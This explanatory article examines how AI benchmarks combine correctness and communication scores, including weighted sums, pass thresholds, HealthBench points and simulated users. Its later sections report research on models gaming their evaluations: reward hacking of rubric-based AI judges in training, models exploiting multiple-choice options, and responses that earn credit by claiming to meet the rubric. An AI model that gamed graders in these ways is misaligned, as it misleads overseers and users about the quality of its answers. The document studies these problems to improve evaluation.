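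The most useful evidence is whether simulated and real users rank agents in the same order. Kim and colleagues' ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.80 with one that the company Arena had derived from real users' coding sessions. The correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.60 for the published SWE-Together ranking and 0.53 for a benchmark with no user. However, with only five models, changing the order of a single pair accounts for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60.

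Sixteen people also read replays of their own coding sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found the simulated replies too formal, and three said the simulated user kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

The ranking also depended on the kind of user the simulator imitated. When the user's opening request was detailed, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of the five models and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. When it was brief, the two swapped places. Each group had only about 30 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so some of this difference may be noise. But if the pattern holds, a benchmark that simulates only users who write detailed requests could lead people who write brief ones to choose the wrong model.

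## How should outcome and communication scores be combined?

A benchmark that measures both the result and the communication produces two scores. AppWorld-UL combines them into a single pass or fail, while SWE-Together reports them separately. This choice can affect which system ranks first.

### Two systems under four rules

Suppose system A answers 80% of tasks correctly, and half of its correct answers are clear to the intended reader. System B answers 70% correctly, and 90% of its correct answers are clear.

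| Rule | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, for comparison | 80 | 70 | A |
| Weighted sum (80% outcome, 20% communication) | 74 | 74 | Tie |
| Pass both | 40 | 63 | B |
| Score communication only on correct work | 50 | 90 | B |
| Separate columns | 80 and 50 | 70 and 90 | Depends on the reader |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 for A and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 for B, so both score 74. Improving either score raises the sum, so a system can make up for errors by writing more clearly. A and B tie only because communication counts for 20%; A would lead if it counted for less, and B would lead if it counted for more. The sum also doesn't show that B gives 23 more answers per hundred that are both correct and clear.

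A sum is riskier if the clarity score also covers wrong answers. Suppose all of A's wrong answers are clear and none of B's are. Overall clarity is then 60% for A and 63% for B. The sums are 76 and 68.6, and A now scores higher because its wrong answers are clear.

Requiring a response to pass both removes that advantage, because a clear but wrong answer scores zero. But a correct answer that is hard to understand also scores zero, so A's 40% doesn't show whether A needs to solve more tasks or explain its solutions better.

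Scoring communication only on correct work, as ProofRank does, also gives no credit for work that is clear but wrong. But on its own, this score ignores how often a system is right. System A's score would rise from 50% to 57% if, in every hundred tasks, it got ten wrong that it now answers correctly but unclearly.

Separate columns would expose that trick and let readers apply their own priorities. They don't show whether A or B is better overall, since each leads in one column. They can also hide how many answers are both correct and clear. If 80% of answers are correct and 60% are clear, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

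One way to choose between the rules is to ask what a correct but unclear answer is worth to the user. Count a clear correct answer as 1, an unclear correct answer as u and a wrong answer as 0. Over 100 tasks,

value of A = 40 + 40u

value of B = 63 + 7u

A is better if u, the value of a correct but unclear answer relative to a clear correct one, is above about 0.7. A mathematician who can decode terse algebra might put u at 0.9, while the shop assistant might put it at 0.2. Grading only outcomes amounts to setting u to 1, and requiring a pass on both scores amounts to setting it to 0. A's lower error rate matters more if wrong answers do harm. With u at 0.5, A becomes the better choice once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds 0.65 times the value of a clear correct one.

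### HealthBench's points

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, uses a weighted sum. It has 5,000 conversations and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, about 48,000 criteria. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

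points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

Negative results count as zero. In one example, a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is dropping. A response earns 10 points if its first two sentences include advice to call for help, 7 if it mentions fluids and 8 if it gives a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never advises the clinician to call for help.

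| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every positive criterion | 10 + 7 + 8 = 25 | 100% |
| The same, but the call for help comes later | 7 + 8 = 15 | 60% |
| Gives fluids and dose, but no call for help | 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 | 20% |
| Mentions fluids only | 7 − 10 = −3 | 0% |

In this example, moving one instruction further down lowers the score by 40 points, although the medical content is the same. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, the criterion requiring an early and clear emergency referral comes under completeness, not communication quality. The share of criteria labelled "communication" can therefore understate how much of the total score depends on communication.

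Ravichandran and colleagues at Synduct tested the company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. It scored 0.75 for communication, 0.73 for accuracy, 0.71 for following instructions, 0.62 for context and 0.58 for completeness. Its overall score of 0.68 doesn't show that it presents information better than it covers what the user needs. A patient might notice the difference between DR. INFO and a system that also scored 0.68 but was more complete and communicated less well.

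*InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, which has 525 cases and a length-adjusted score. The score drops by 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points out of 100. This discourages padding, but it penalizes necessary explanation just as much.

### Can better weights fix a sum?

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting some elements above others without a transparent reason. Even carefully chosen weights can give the essential part of a task a small share of the score. Finance experts set the weights of 129 criteria for *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets. The accuracy of the final calculation has the largest weight, 10.36%, so a spreadsheet that failed only this criterion would still score almost 90%. The whole category for the model's outputs and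 executive summary gets 4%.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) turns this calculation into a general check. It calculates how much of the score a response could keep after failing a criterion that experts consider essential.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of equal weights ranking a wrong answer above a correct one. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gives a wrong answer but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are the only criteria, the wrong response scores two thirds and the correct one scores one third.

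Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and to give the one it judges more important a fixed multiple of the other's weight. With a multiple of 3 and two minor criteria, correctness gets 60% of the weight, so a right answer that fails both minor criteria still beats a wrong answer that meets them. But with four minor criteria, correctness would get only 3/7 of the weight, and a wrong answer that met all four would win again. Requiring answers to be correct removes this problem, whereas reweighting only makes it rarer.

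The method did better than equal weights on six sets of human or designed preferences. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing how criteria were weighted and added up when the criteria and verdicts stayed the same. That suggests evaluators should put more effort into choosing criteria than into adjusting their weights.

### EverydayBench's pass mark

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a weighted sum with a pass mark. Its 77 tasks are everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or comparing products, and agents can choose their own solution. Programs check things like arithmetic and file structure, and a language model checks claims against the web pages the agent cites. An AI judge then uses these findings to score each part of the delivered work from 1 to 5.

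A task passes if the weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3. Agents don't have to pass every check, because a minor fault, such as a cited page that no longer loads, may matter little to the user.

An agent that scored 4 out of 5 on every part would get 80% and fail. If a task had five equally weighted parts, an agent that scored 5 on four of them and 2 on the other would average 88%, and would fail only because each part requires at least a 3. Such uneven scores are rare, though. Without the minimum, only 5 more of 1,463 runs would have passed.

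The overall cut-off matters much more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first by passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%), but other cut-offs would have given very different pass rates.

| Model | Pass rate at 75% | Pass rate at 85% | Pass rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 54.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8% | 54.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.3% | 42.9% | 11.7% |
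| GPT-6 Luna | 62.3% | 29.9% | 5.2% |

The overall ranking barely changed between cut-offs of 75% and 90%, but the gap between some pairs of models depended on the cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did equally well at 75%, but Sol was 13 points ahead at 85%. The pass rate is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often an agent's work is good enough, unless users share the benchmark's standard.

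A pass rate also doesn't show why work failed. Huang and colleagues had a model classify every part that scored below 5. For four of the best configurations, they found 29.5 research faults per 100 parts, 16.5 failures to meet needs the user hadn't stated, and 11.3 faults in writing up the result. In about half of the failures to meet unstated needs, the agent had looked into the issue but hadn't properly reported it. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, discovered that official US figures for software developers also include testers, but its table and summary didn't mention this. Its developer would need to improve how it reports findings, but if it had never found the problem, they would need to improve its research.

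*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses another kind of threshold. Each case has 30 criteria, and physicians helped set how many of them a response must cover to get any credit. This threshold blocks thin answers, but a response could still reach it while missing the most important point.

### Multiple-choice answers with reasons

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* requires models to pass on both outcome and communication in multiple-choice tests. The 21 models tested had to choose an answer and justify their verdict on each option. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from a new set of 500 about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the final answer was graded.

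Adding a communication requirement will almost always lower scores, because it can only remove passes. How much of the drop reflects the models themselves depends on why correct answers failed the requirement. One reason is that the model guessed. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 70%. If it couldn't justify its lucky guesses, its score would drop to 60%, which is a more accurate measure of what it knows.

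Models can also work backwards from the answer options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options did significantly better than they did without options, because they exploited information in them. Requiring models to give reasons could expose some of this, although a model may invent a good justification for an answer it reached by elimination.

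Grader errors can also lower the score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and justifies all four options well, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of good justifications. If the errors are independent, the grader accepts all four justifications only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, and the model's score drops from 80% to 65%.

Grader error could therefore account for the smallest falls. It is less likely to explain the largest, because a model that started at 80% would lose 45 points only if the grader wrongly rejected more than half of its correct answers. A lenient grader would make the fall too small. Experts could separate grader error from poor explanations by reading a sample of the correct answers and recording which explanations they would accept.

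### Training on the combined score

A developer can also use the combined score as a training reward, and the model may then learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training small models on medical and scientific questions. During training, one AI judge decided which criteria each response met. A panel of three stronger models checked its decisions but did not affect the reward.

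Models trained with a weak judge increasingly exploited its mistakes. Of the criteria the judge newly credited on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of error, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a point the response didn't state.

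Even with the stronger judge, the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
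| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric's weights explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% was on criteria for making true claims or leaving out unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share it met of the criteria for accuracy and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even if it had met none of the latter, its total score would have lost only about 4 points, far less than it gained by including more. Its responses also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims.

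The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench also mostly reward answers for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. A list of facts to include is easier to write than a list of all the ways an answer could mislead. But an answer can cover the right topics and still be wrong. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested models, now old, on tasks such as summarising legal cases. The outputs addressed more than 67% of the required points, yet the best model's F1 score for matching the experts' content was 26.8%.

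Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up in the training experiment only once, and they used AI judges, which are prone to the halo effect, for the rubric-free verdicts. They also didn't test whether changing the weights or adding penalties would prevent the decline.

Generic communication criteria are particularly easy to satisfy with polish. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a model could meet "well-organized" on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. It therefore omits randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed template less reliable. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses a cruder trick, where responses earn credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. A second judge regrades those responses and must quote text that supports each content criterion.

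If the reward instead required both correctness and clarity, a model that rarely achieved both would get little guidance. The values in the earlier example avoid this by giving partial credit to answers that are correct but unclear. This reward could still give undeserved credit for polish, but only on correct answers. It would also need a reliable check of correctness, which is often unavailable for medical advice and research proofs.

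### One number or several

A single combined score is useful because a buyer has to choose one system and training needs a reward that ranks one response above another. An agreed formula also stops developers from advertising whichever score makes their model look better.

A single combined score can also make judgements more consistent. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) analysed reviews for a machine learning conference, where reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and then give an overall rating. Different reviewers turned similar scores into different ratings. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of the decisions on papers would have changed if all reviewers had combined the scores in the same way. People reading outcome and communication scores in separate columns would probably also combine them differently.

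A formula that applies the same priorities to everyone will suit some users badly, and it may not reflect how people make decisions. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. Similarly, a patient might refuse to give up any accuracy for clarity until accuracy reaches a certain level, and then care mostly about clarity.

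Averages can also hide the qualities on which systems differ most. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in simulated conversations about topics such as learning and health. Scores for helpful behaviour spanned 15.9 points, while scores for avoiding harmful behaviour spanned 38.6. The ranking changed with the weights used in the aggregate score, so the paper also reports a profile of each model.

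Evaluators can do the same for correctness and communication by publishing four counts alongside any headline score. These are the counts for the two systems if all of A's wrong answers are clear and none of B's are.

| System | Correct and clear | Correct and unclear | Wrong and clear | Wrong and unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 63 | 7 | 0 | 30 |

A reader can use these counts to calculate every score in the first table, or apply different weights. The counts also show that all of A's wrong answers are clear enough to persuade someone, a risk that none of those scores reveals.
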